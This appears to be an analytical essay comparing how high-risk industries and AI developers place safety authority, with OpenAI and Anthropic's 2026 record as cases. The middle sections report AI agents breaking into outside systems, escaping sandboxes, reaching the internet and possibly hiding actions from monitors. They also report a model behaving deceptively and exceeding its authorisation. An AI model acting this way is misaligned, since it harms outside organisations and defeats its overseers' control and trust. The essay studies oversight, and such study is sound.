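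Naval Reactors holds both the technical knowledge and the authority over safety. The board stressed that the organisation doesn't simply leave safety to a separate oversight department. The engineers who own the technical requirements are also responsible for safety, so they don't have to persuade a less informed reviewer that a problem is real, and no reviewer has to extract the facts from them.

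Naval Reactors also works to preserve and share what its staff know, including bad news. Its director serves for at least eight years, and key headquarters staff rotate into the field. Staff record the reason for every technical requirement, so that later engineers know what might go wrong if they relax it. They report problems through more than one channel. If nobody dissents from a proposal, managers are expected to examine it critically themselves. During Columbia's flight, by contrast, NASA's managers announced that the foam was harmless before the analysis was complete.

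But the fleet operates the ships and is responsible for their missions, while Naval Reactors sets the limits within which the fleet may operate the reactors. According to the board, the Navy separates technical authority over safety from the programme managers who answer for costs and schedules. At NASA, the shuttle programme had that authority as well as control of costs and schedules.

An AI developer that puts safety under a research executive would therefore resemble Naval Reactors only if that executive wasn't also responsible for release dates or progress against competitors. Otherwise, it would look more like the shuttle programme. The Naval Reactors example supports combining safety with engineering expertise and keeping both separate from the people responsible for the schedule.

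The Navy separates more of the work in SUBSAFE, its programme to prevent submarines from flooding, which it started two months after losing USS Thresher in 1963. A separate organisation with its own technical expertise verifies that each submarine meets the requirements. A programme manager who wants to change a requirement needs approval from both that organisation and the technical authority. The board considered the programme relatively immune to budget pressure.

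The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force, is fully separate from the companies that build them and still knows the rockets in depth. It follows a launch from the design requirements until after the flight, runs its own laboratories and is free of schedule and cost pressures. In 2003 it employed about 2,200 technical staff, compared with the 24 engineers in the FAA office overseeing Boeing. An independent checker can know enough to disagree with the builder, but a customer or government has to pay for a large second group of experts.

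### How far to trust the comparisons

The board reported that launches checked by the Aerospace Corporation failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. The figures came from an Aerospace Corporation briefing. The two groups may also have differed in their rockets, payloads and budgets, so it is unclear how much of the fivefold difference is due to the independent checks.

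The record of Naval Reactors has a similar weakness. If accidents happened at random about once in 1,800 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in 5,500 would be about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower than that. The record is good evidence that the reactors were safe, but weaker evidence that the organisation's structure made them safe, because nobody ran the same reactors with a different structure. The Navy also chose conservative designs, trained its crews intensively and didn't have to sell its reactors in a competitive market.

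NASA's later record doesn't show whether the reforms after Columbia worked either. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew before NASA retired it in 2011. But NASA had lost two shuttles in the previous 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 flights safely without any reform. NASA had also changed the foam and begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit.

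Famous disasters are a poor sample because investigators start with an accident and look back for warnings. They would probably also find ignored memos and unclear responsibilities at organisations that never had an accident. Challenger's safety structure had been in place for many successful flights. US airlines had only one passenger fatality from 2010 to 2018, while the FAA was delegating much of its certification work. The House committee argued that this record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent. The record could equally mean that delegation usually works when the design is familiar and the manufacturer reports problems honestly.

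Selection also affects the good examples. The Columbia board looked for organisations with excellent safety records and then described what they had in common. Some organisations with independent technical authorities may have had serious accidents, but the board would not have included them.

Organizational structure was rarely the only thing that changed before an accident. NASA had cut its safety workforce as the shuttle flew more often, and Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. A well-placed safety team with too few people might have missed the same dangers. The Gujarat experiment largely avoids these problems because it assigned the new rules to plants at random, but auditing pollution is much simpler than judging whether a shuttle or an AI model is safe.

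### Differences from AI

AI developers have no settled engineering standards like those for reactors or aircraft. Naval Reactors can give its engineers control over technical requirements because decades of work have established what many of those requirements should be. A rule about waivers is also useful only if there are standards to waive. NASA's engineers could recognise O-ring damage as a departure from the design, whereas an AI developer may not know whether a strange result is a fault in the model, a fault in the test or a new ability. Without settled standards, safety decisions depend more on judgement, so contact with researchers and freedom from bias both matter more.

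The Gujarat remedy is also harder to copy in AI evaluation, because two evaluators using different harnesses may get different scores, with no agreed true value to check them against. With a chimney, a second inspector can repeat the measurement and compare the result with a legal limit. Paying evaluators for accuracy would work best on narrow questions with checkable answers, such as whether a safeguard stops a known attack.

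AI products also change much faster than aircraft or submarines. The FAA and Boeing spent years certifying the MAX, and a submarine stays in service for decades, so a checker has time to learn the design. An outside assessor of AI models may have only weeks before a new version makes some of what they have learned out of date. Naval Reactors keeps its director for at least eight years, while Heidecke left OpenAI about two years after he became head of safety systems. The faster pace strengthens the case for having assessors work alongside researchers throughout development, but it also increases the kind of schedule pressure that investigators found at NASA and Boeing.

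Finally, knowledge of frontier models is concentrated in a few companies. The FAA struggled to oversee Boeing even though many engineers outside the company understood aircraft. An AI regulator would have fewer experts to hire and could not learn much about an unreleased model without its developer's help, so it would be more likely to end up like the FAA, with the power to refuse approval but too little knowledge to judge when it should. Developers' own safety staff can get this knowledge more easily, but like Boeing's representatives, they depend on the company for their careers.

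## What has happened at AI developers

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff often enough since 2023 that supporters of both integration and separation can find examples in its history. Supporters of integration would expect safety teams separate from research to struggle to get computing power and attention, and the company to act on dangers sooner when those teams are moved closer to research. Supporters of separation would expect safety staff under a research executive to lose arguments when a launch is near, and the company to slow down mainly when a written rule, an accident or outside pressure leaves it little choice.

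Both sides expect a team to achieve little if it has no budget of its own and no power to stop anything, so the failure of such a team can't settle the dispute. Much of the evidence from OpenAI's early history is of this kind.

### OpenAI's safety teams before the merger

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" while safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Bloomberg, OpenAI then said that it was closing the team and "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". Chen gave a similar reason for the merger two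 years later.

Superalignment's history does not show whether separation of duties works, because the team developed methods for future models and did not approve current ones. The team was also always close to research, since the chief scientist helped to run it. Supporters of integration can still cite the case, because the team had a famous leader and a public promise of computing power, but the people who controlled the computers wanted them for other work. The team had no way to enforce the promise, such as a computing budget under its own control or a board that checked whether the company had delivered.

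Merging a safety team into research preserves its expertise only if the staff stay. OpenAI lost knowledge along with its Superalignment team. The publication Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had left within a few months. Excluding administrators and press officers, ten staff had contributed to a December 2023 announcement of Superalignment's research grants, and only three were still at the company.

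Two smaller OpenAI groups advised on broader questions. AGI Readiness covered how well prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI, and Mission Alignment covered whether OpenAI's work still served its stated mission. As advisers, they had influence only while executives wanted their advice. The Next Web lists AGI Readiness among the safety structures that OpenAI has dismantled. Joshua Achiam, the former head of Mission Alignment, became chief futurist and then left in summer 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*.

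The Preparedness team is more relevant, because its job was to judge how dangerous models were. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes its early leadership. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on reasoning in July 2024, several months after the team began work. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 to become what he called "an intern" on a healthcare team. A spokesperson said then that several teams shared the preparedness work. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026, ran Preparedness for about five months before moving to a narrower job on AI that improves itself.

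The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's work to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. It gave the same statement to ETV Bharat, which published it in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August.

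The two accounts differ on whether a team still exists but largely agree on who does the work. The arrangement also resembles the one the spokesperson described in 2025, so some of the change may have happened earlier than the August report implied.

The Next Web objected that no single team now has all the information. It also said, in favour of the change, that warnings can go unread in a central risk department whose staff work far from the models, and that many security organisations have moved such work next to the engineers for that reason. Both points are fair, but before the Hugging Face attack, different people at OpenAI each had part of the evidence and nobody combined it. Specialists spread across several teams could repeat that mistake unless Jain has the time and staff to combine what they find.

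OpenAI's history is evidence against separating safety teams only on the organisation chart. The company's executives could withhold resources from, reassign or dissolve each of these teams because every team depended on them for money and staff. None had the protections that the Columbia board wanted for NASA's engineers, such as funding from outside the programme and sole authority to grant waivers. It is still unknown how a safety team with those protections would fare at an AI developer.

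### The pauses and the shelved release

On 7 August 2026, four weeks after Wired reported the merger, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. Over the next two months, the company made several more decisions to slow down.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Slowed work on Astra and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security rules | Internal tests of Astra |
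| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in RL training of models meant for release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold | The Hugging Face attack and the Astra tests |
| Early September | Classified Astra as Critical and began releasing it with restrictions | Further tests |
| 20 September | Began an 11-day pause covering its most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet |
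| 28 September | Confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of that model |

The 7 August decision is good evidence that the merged organisation could restrain itself. OpenAI said Astra played no part in the Hugging Face attack, and the worrying results came from its own tests, which outsiders could not see. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* described the slowdown as one of the first times a developer publicly held back a model over security. OpenAI also acted on uncertain results when it could have waited for firmer ones.

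But OpenAI was following a written rule. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown, and OpenAI had adopted that version of the framework more than a year before the merger. In the economic models, too, a fixed limit sometimes did better than case-by-case judgement. The Next Web adds that OpenAI hasn't said who made the August decision. Glaese, Jain, the Safety Advisory Group or Altman may have pressed for it, and what the decision shows about the merger depends on who did.

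The training pause announced on 18 August is weaker evidence, because almost any developer would stop to fix problems after its agents had broken into another company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed its new measures to two developments, the attack and the Astra results. Altman gave a more general explanation in remarks reported in EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. He said that capabilities had begun to advance much faster and that OpenAI had committed to step in when they outpaced its safety work. But politicians had also become involved. House Democrats had written to OpenAI and Anthropic to demand answers about rogue agents, and TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reported the slowdown alongside a threat of Senate action from Bernie Sanders.

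Some details of the August pause still favour integration. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each workload before allowing it to resume. Many workloads had to wait for staff to rebuild their environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. The Superalignment team had complained of a shortage of computing power, so this priority was an improvement, at least while the repairs lasted.

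Glaese also defended the slowdown in public, saying in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* that OpenAI would meet higher safety standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development". An executive with authority over both research and safety can order a pause that a separate head of safety would have to negotiate for, but can also refuse one in private.

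The September pause followed another escape on 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a configuration error and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That was far longer than the 30 minutes the August rules allowed for checking a severe alert. The alert may have reached staff late, or they may not have considered it severe.

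OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Staff repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

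The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had described further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Eleven days may have been long enough, but supporters of integration still have to contend with the fact that the company that wanted to resume training also judged whether it was safe to do so, and told the public three weeks afterwards.

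The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to attribute to pressure. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but found faults in its own tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. The model had also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in some tests. Mint reports that OpenAI faced a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. A model that doesn't give up is more useful on long tasks, but it is also more likely to look for a way around a restriction. Weighing the two well requires understanding both the training and its dangers, so the case supports premises 1 and 2.

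The decision may not have required much restraint. Customers don't want a model that misreports its work, so safety and commercial interest both supported the decision. OpenAI had also stopped its most capable models from using tools a week earlier, so launching a stronger agent would have been hard to defend.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI is equally likely to be a developer that slows down on its own judgement or one that does so only under pressure. If the self-restraining kind would pause after an attack like the one on Hugging Face 95% of the time, and the other kind 85% of the time, the August pause raises the probability that OpenAI restrains itself from 50% to only 53%. If the two kinds would shelve a model like GPT-6.1 Astra 50% and 20% of the time, that decision alone raises the probability from 50% to 71%. Whatever the exact figures, a step that nearly every developer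 would take is only weak evidence that a developer restrains itself. A developer may also restrain itself because of its leaders or its written rules, in which case it might have done the same with a separate safety department.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October. All three had co-written the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which Mark Chen also signed. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had proposed that developers agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

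Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* carries The Wall Street Journal's account of the events before the dismissals. On 1 September, The Information claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had helped METR read the Hugging Face logs. Some of the researchers had exchanged messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had set the messages to disappear. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

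The researchers believe that the stated grounds were a pretext. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he learned in a meeting with the head of safety that OpenAI no longer trusted him. He said that the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, that this communication was his job, and that OpenAI put nothing in writing. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni similarly said that the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

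Wang was given a different reason: that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. In an open letter summarised in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three added that board members and senior executives had known about their outside contacts.

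OpenAI's research leaders replied in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the letter that developers should preserve monitorability. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, which makes the explanation Wang received harder to understand. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI cited a "pattern of misconduct" but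 gave no public details.

Outsiders don't know what information the three allegedly mishandled, whether any of it reached the press, or whether OpenAI would have fired a less outspoken employee for the same conduct. The company may have good legal or practical reasons for saying so little. The newsletter thezvi acknowledges this and reports that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers. Their opinions mostly reflect the company's earlier conduct and can't establish what happened in this case.

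If OpenAI fired the three for opposing designs that are harder to monitor, then the merged organisation punished people for supplying the knowledge that integration is supposed to bring into research decisions. If they leaked secrets, the case has little to do with how the organisation is structured. Before the merger, OpenAI had also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher on Superalignment, over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he lost his job in April 2024 and said that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

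According to the Journal, OpenAI said that Glaese wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property during METR's investigation, while Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. An executive who answers for both research and safety has to settle such a conflict within her own department. A separate head of safety could have taken Korbak's side in front of the chief executive or the board, but she might also have agreed with Glaese, because protecting designs is a reasonable aim. Anthropic, for example, told its staff not to share model architectures with METR, even though it gave METR's people access similar to that of employees.

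Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside organisations, and Wang worries that employees won't tell auditors what is going on. Both are parties to the dispute, and nobody has surveyed the staff. The staff's fear is plausible, though, because the letter had to include a request that OpenAI set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. Researchers who don't know which conversations could get them fired will have fewer of them, whoever their manager is. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but METR was among the embedded assessors that OpenAI announced in November.

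### Anthropic's record

Anthropic built itself around the idea that safety research has to be done at a company that trains frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the company's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and uses it to attract staff and customers, and competitors then copy it. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

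In February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Supporters of separation would expect this, because the people the pledge might have stopped were able to rewrite it. But the same could happen at a company with a separate safety department if its chief executive feared falling behind.

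Integration didn't prevent accidents either. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. In August it announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. The pause came after the break-ins, as it did at OpenAI.

In late November, Anthropic announced that it was moving the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said no accident had prompted the delay, and that he wanted the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new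 frontier models and imposed a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others would follow, including leaders of capability work. This supports integration better than anything in OpenAI's early history, because people who have trained frontier models know where faults arise, and a company that treats safety as part of research can move them quickly. But Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the staff could return to capability work just as quickly.

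Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay means much, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. The company had disclosed the delay as a risk factor in its prospectus of 26 October, five weeks before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. It also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, although index funds had to buy the stock that day.

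The same author concedes that the prospectus is also evidence in Anthropic's favour, because a company that lies to investors runs a legal risk. Anthropic may have lost more from an earlier delay. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. His own account is again the main evidence for the motive. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice in ways that are not obvious.

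Amodei, who heads the best-known integrated developer, doesn't expect integration to produce enough restraint by itself. In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In November he proposed a law that would let regulators block training runs, internal use or releases that pose an unacceptable risk. He argued that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public.

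### Few companies and many changes

So few companies build frontier models that even a perfect correlation between company structure and accidents would be weak evidence. Suppose two of four developers integrated safety with research, the other two had separate safety departments, and two of the four had serious accidents. If structure made no difference, there would still be a one in six chance that those two would be the integrated ones. The actual record is less informative. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, and if the second-hand account of OpenAI's earlier reporting line is right, both companies had already integrated safety with research.

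Comparing OpenAI before and after July doesn't help much either. Within about two months, the company changed its head of safety, the reporting line and the organisation of its preparedness work. It also lost several senior executives, prepared to sell shares to the public, dealt with the Hugging Face attack and tested a much more dangerous model. Any of these could have made it more or less cautious. The merger was also partly a response to faster release cycles, according to Chen's memo. Faster releases could cause more incidents even if the merger made each release safer.

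Comparing OpenAI with its competitors would require knowing who can stop a model at each company, but the press mostly covers speed. The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, for example, contrasts the two companies' pace in August. A difference in pace could come from their safety structures, but also from how capable their models were or from the accident OpenAI had just had.

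Much of the evidence also comes from the developers themselves, so a company that searches harder for incidents will appear more dangerous than one with the same problems and weaker monitoring. OpenAI, for example, reviewed its agents' activity after July and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions.

The Next Web suggested judging OpenAI by whether it announces its next pause or someone else discovers it. OpenAI passed that test in September, when it disclosed the escape within five days. But the test covers only cases where a developer paused. A fair comparison of structures would also need cases where safety staff asked for a delay and research leaders refused, which developers have little reason to publish.

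## Ways to keep the knowledge shared and the approval separate

Until such cases come to light, people have to judge a developer's arrangements mainly by their design: what information reaches a reviewer, who makes the decision, who manages the reviewer and where the arrangement tends to fail. A developer can choose from several internal arrangements and combine them.

### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide risk work under the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who would do what at an AI developer.

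The first line is the researchers and product staff, whose work creates the risk and who manage it from day to day. At a research lab, that responsibility starts with the lead of each project and ends with an executive such as the chief scientist. The second line gives the researchers expertise they lack, and monitors and challenges how they handle risk. Schuett puts risk managers and legal advisers in this line, with a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. The third line is internal audit, which checks everyone else's work and reports to the board.

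This model may partly appeal to supporters of integration, because researchers stay responsible for the dangers they understand best. But the risk managers have no veto unless the company gives them one. Schuett counts a legal team as part of the second line only if it has no decision-making power. So when a developer announces that it has adopted the model, the public learns who gives advice but still doesn't know who can block a decision.

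Schuett also advises against simply handing the second line's work to existing technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely see risk management as their job. OpenAI's safety department fits the framework awkwardly because it does the work of two lines, both improving models and judging them.

Critics of the model point to its failures in finance. Risk managers who work closely with profit-making staff can come to share their appetite for risk, and often lack the skill to challenge them. The managers may not realise they see only what those staff choose to show them. When several departments share responsibility for a danger, each may assume that another has dealt with it.

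Even so, in a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. Regulators recommended it after the 2008 financial crisis, which may explain much of its popularity.

### Internal audit

Company directors often work part-time and rely heavily on what executives tell them. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that a board needs an independent source of information inside the company. A chief risk officer reports how large a risk is, and the head of audit tells the board how far to trust that report. As a cautionary example, he cites OpenAI in 2023, where directors who reportedly felt that Sam Altman had withheld information dismissed him and then had to resign. He concedes that it is hard to tell whether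 auditors would have changed anything.

At an AI developer, auditors could ask which dangerous capabilities nobody had tested, sit in on discussions of test results, and check whether staff were taking the company's safety framework seriously or only completing the required steps. They wouldn't approve releases, but they would report any faults to the directors, who would then have to act. An audit can therefore fail if it comes too late or if the directors do nothing.

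The evidence that internal audit works is modest. Schuett cites a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, which compared audited and unaudited units within the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk, but their perception is a weak measure of safety.

How useful auditors are depends on how the company sets up their work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares the options for scope, staffing, frequency and access.

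An audit of a model checks whether the tests for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards work. It gives the most direct evidence, but it is expensive and soon goes out of date. An audit of the surrounding systems covers access controls, monitoring and incident response, and its findings last longer. An audit of governance examines who makes decisions and whether staff can escalate a concern. It is the cheapest of the three, but it can miss failing controls if the procedures are good. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, yet it had left known flaws unpatched. At OpenAI in June 2026, an audit of systems would probably have been the most useful, because staff had found the agents' message board but the news had not reached the people who later needed it.

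Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. In-house auditors know the company and can read secret material without it leaving the company, but the public may think the company is just checking its own work. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company must share more secrets with it, and the firm may also want to sell the company other services. A company can change its approach over time. The British bank Monzo moved from fully outsourced to largely in-house audit between 2018 and 2024.

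Yearly audits are standard for high-risk areas in other industries. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI releases at about 110 days, so about three releases could pass between yearly audits. Quarterly audits would keep pace, but answering the auditors' questions takes a lot of staff time. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, nearly half the gap between releases, and gives only limited assurance. Yearly audits therefore suit governance, which changes slowly, but models may need extra audits after an incident or an unexpected jump in capability.

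Auditors also need different kinds of material. Policies and organisation charts show what should happen, and internal reports and system documentation show how the company plans to do it. Interviews and incident records show what staff did. Test results, logs and code let an auditor check whether a safety claim is true. An auditor with only the policies could confirm that somebody had signed a safety assessment, but not that the assessment was right. A developer can limit leaks by giving auditors different levels of access, letting them read sensitive files only in a secure room, or ending their access after a set time.

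### Safety specialists inside research teams

A safety specialist who works in a research team learns things an auditor would find out months later. She hears why the team changed a grader and can read the logs while a run is still going. The research lead still makes the everyday technical decisions. Her manager works outside research and decides her pay and promotion. If she and the lead disagree about a danger, she can go to her manager, who approves or refuses the next step.

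This arrangement can fail even if the reporting lines stay the same. After a year with the same team, the specialist may share its hopes for the model, as risk managers in banks have come to share the outlook of the staff they watched. The lead can also stop inviting her to meetings, or tell her manager that she is hard to work with. The manager therefore needs other evidence of the quality of her work, such as whether later tests confirmed the problems she raised.

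A safety specialist has a conflict of interest if she helps to design a training environment and then assesses it. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before auditors check controls they recently helped to design. A developer could apply the same rule by having the specialist advise the team while a colleague from outside the team reviews the result. It could also move specialists to a new team between training runs. Moving them during a run would waste the knowledge that justified placing them there.

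### Thresholds fixed in advance

With a capability threshold, part of the decision is made before anyone has a finished model to defend. The people who write the rule need to understand the threat, and those who apply it need good test results. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the ideal rule as a pair of measurable conditions: if a model reaches a given level of risk, its safeguards must reach a matching level of effectiveness.

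Companies' actual rules leave more room for judgement. All twelve frameworks in the study scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. OpenAI gives indicative test scores but bases its decision on all the evidence. How well the threshold protects against bias therefore depends on the people who interpret that evidence.

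A company can also change the rule. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. xAI's Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Anthropic also weakened a commitment when it removed its pause pledge in February 2026, but it published its reasons at length, so outsiders could at least dispute them.

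OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These are real conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, even though it has an interest in launching its own model.

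A developer could make its thresholds harder to evade by applying any weaker threshold only to models it has not yet started to train. Its executives could still correct a badly chosen threshold, but the change wouldn't help them launch a model already in training.

### Safety cases with a separate challenger

The people who trained a model are usually best placed to write its safety case because they know what it depends on, but they are also the most likely to believe it. A developer can address this by having them write the case, another group look for flaws in it, and someone outside both groups make the decision.

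According to Stelling and colleagues, a safety case for a frontier model usually relies on one or more of three arguments: that the model can't do the harm (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), or that the model is unlikely to try (alignment). The challengers need different skills for each. They have to be good at elicitation to test an inability argument, and at breaking through safeguards to test a control argument.

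To support a claim that an agent in training can't harm outside systems, the research team might show that the sandbox has no internet access and that a monitor watches for escapes. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent has a 5% chance of escaping during a run and that the monitor misses 10% of escapes. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.5%. But if half of all escapes also let the agent disable the monitor, the chance is 2.75%, more than five times as high. A challenger should therefore look for weaknesses that the safeguards share. At OpenAI in 2026, the service that supplied software packages was a shared weakness, because agents used it both to contact each other and to reach the internet.

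The arrangement fails if the challengers see only the evidence the authors selected, so they need to be able to read the logs and run their own tests. A safety case can also go out of date after approval, when somebody gives the model a new tool or connects another service. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk may no longer hold. Staff can use such a list to see which changes should trigger a new review.

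### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's rules give its Safety Advisory Group plenty of information but little authority. Staff send the group a Capabilities Report with the test results, and the group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for more tests. A Safeguards Report then sets out how harm could still occur, how well the protections work and what risk remains. The group can recommend release, recommend stronger protections or ask for more evidence. If its members disagree, the chair decides what the group recommends.

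The chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster" by declining to take part. Leadership appoints the chair and the members for one-year terms. According to Obsolete, the chair in April 2025 was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, and the company had not named the other members.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. Obsolete reports that when OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included Altman, the chief scientist and the heads of several safety teams, so some of them were overseeing their own work. By September 2024 Altman had left the committee and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was to chair it. The framework lets the committee review decisions and demand reports. According to the passage Stelling and colleagues quote, the board "may reverse a decision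 and/or mandate a revised course of action".

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and this committee. As the framework is worded, the committee's power is closer to a power to intervene than to the power to approve or reject new models that TecnoAndroid describes. A release can go ahead unless the directors step in, so they have to learn of a problem in time and understand it. Christiano should be able to follow a technical dispute better than most directors, but he still depends on what the company shows him.

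Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an executive with an explicit safety role. Under the policy in force from May 2025, the officer's duties include approving relevant training and deployment decisions and checking whether the company puts enough resources into the policy. The officer and the chief executive receive the reports on capabilities and safeguards, then share their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Staff can report breaches to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer can go to the directors.

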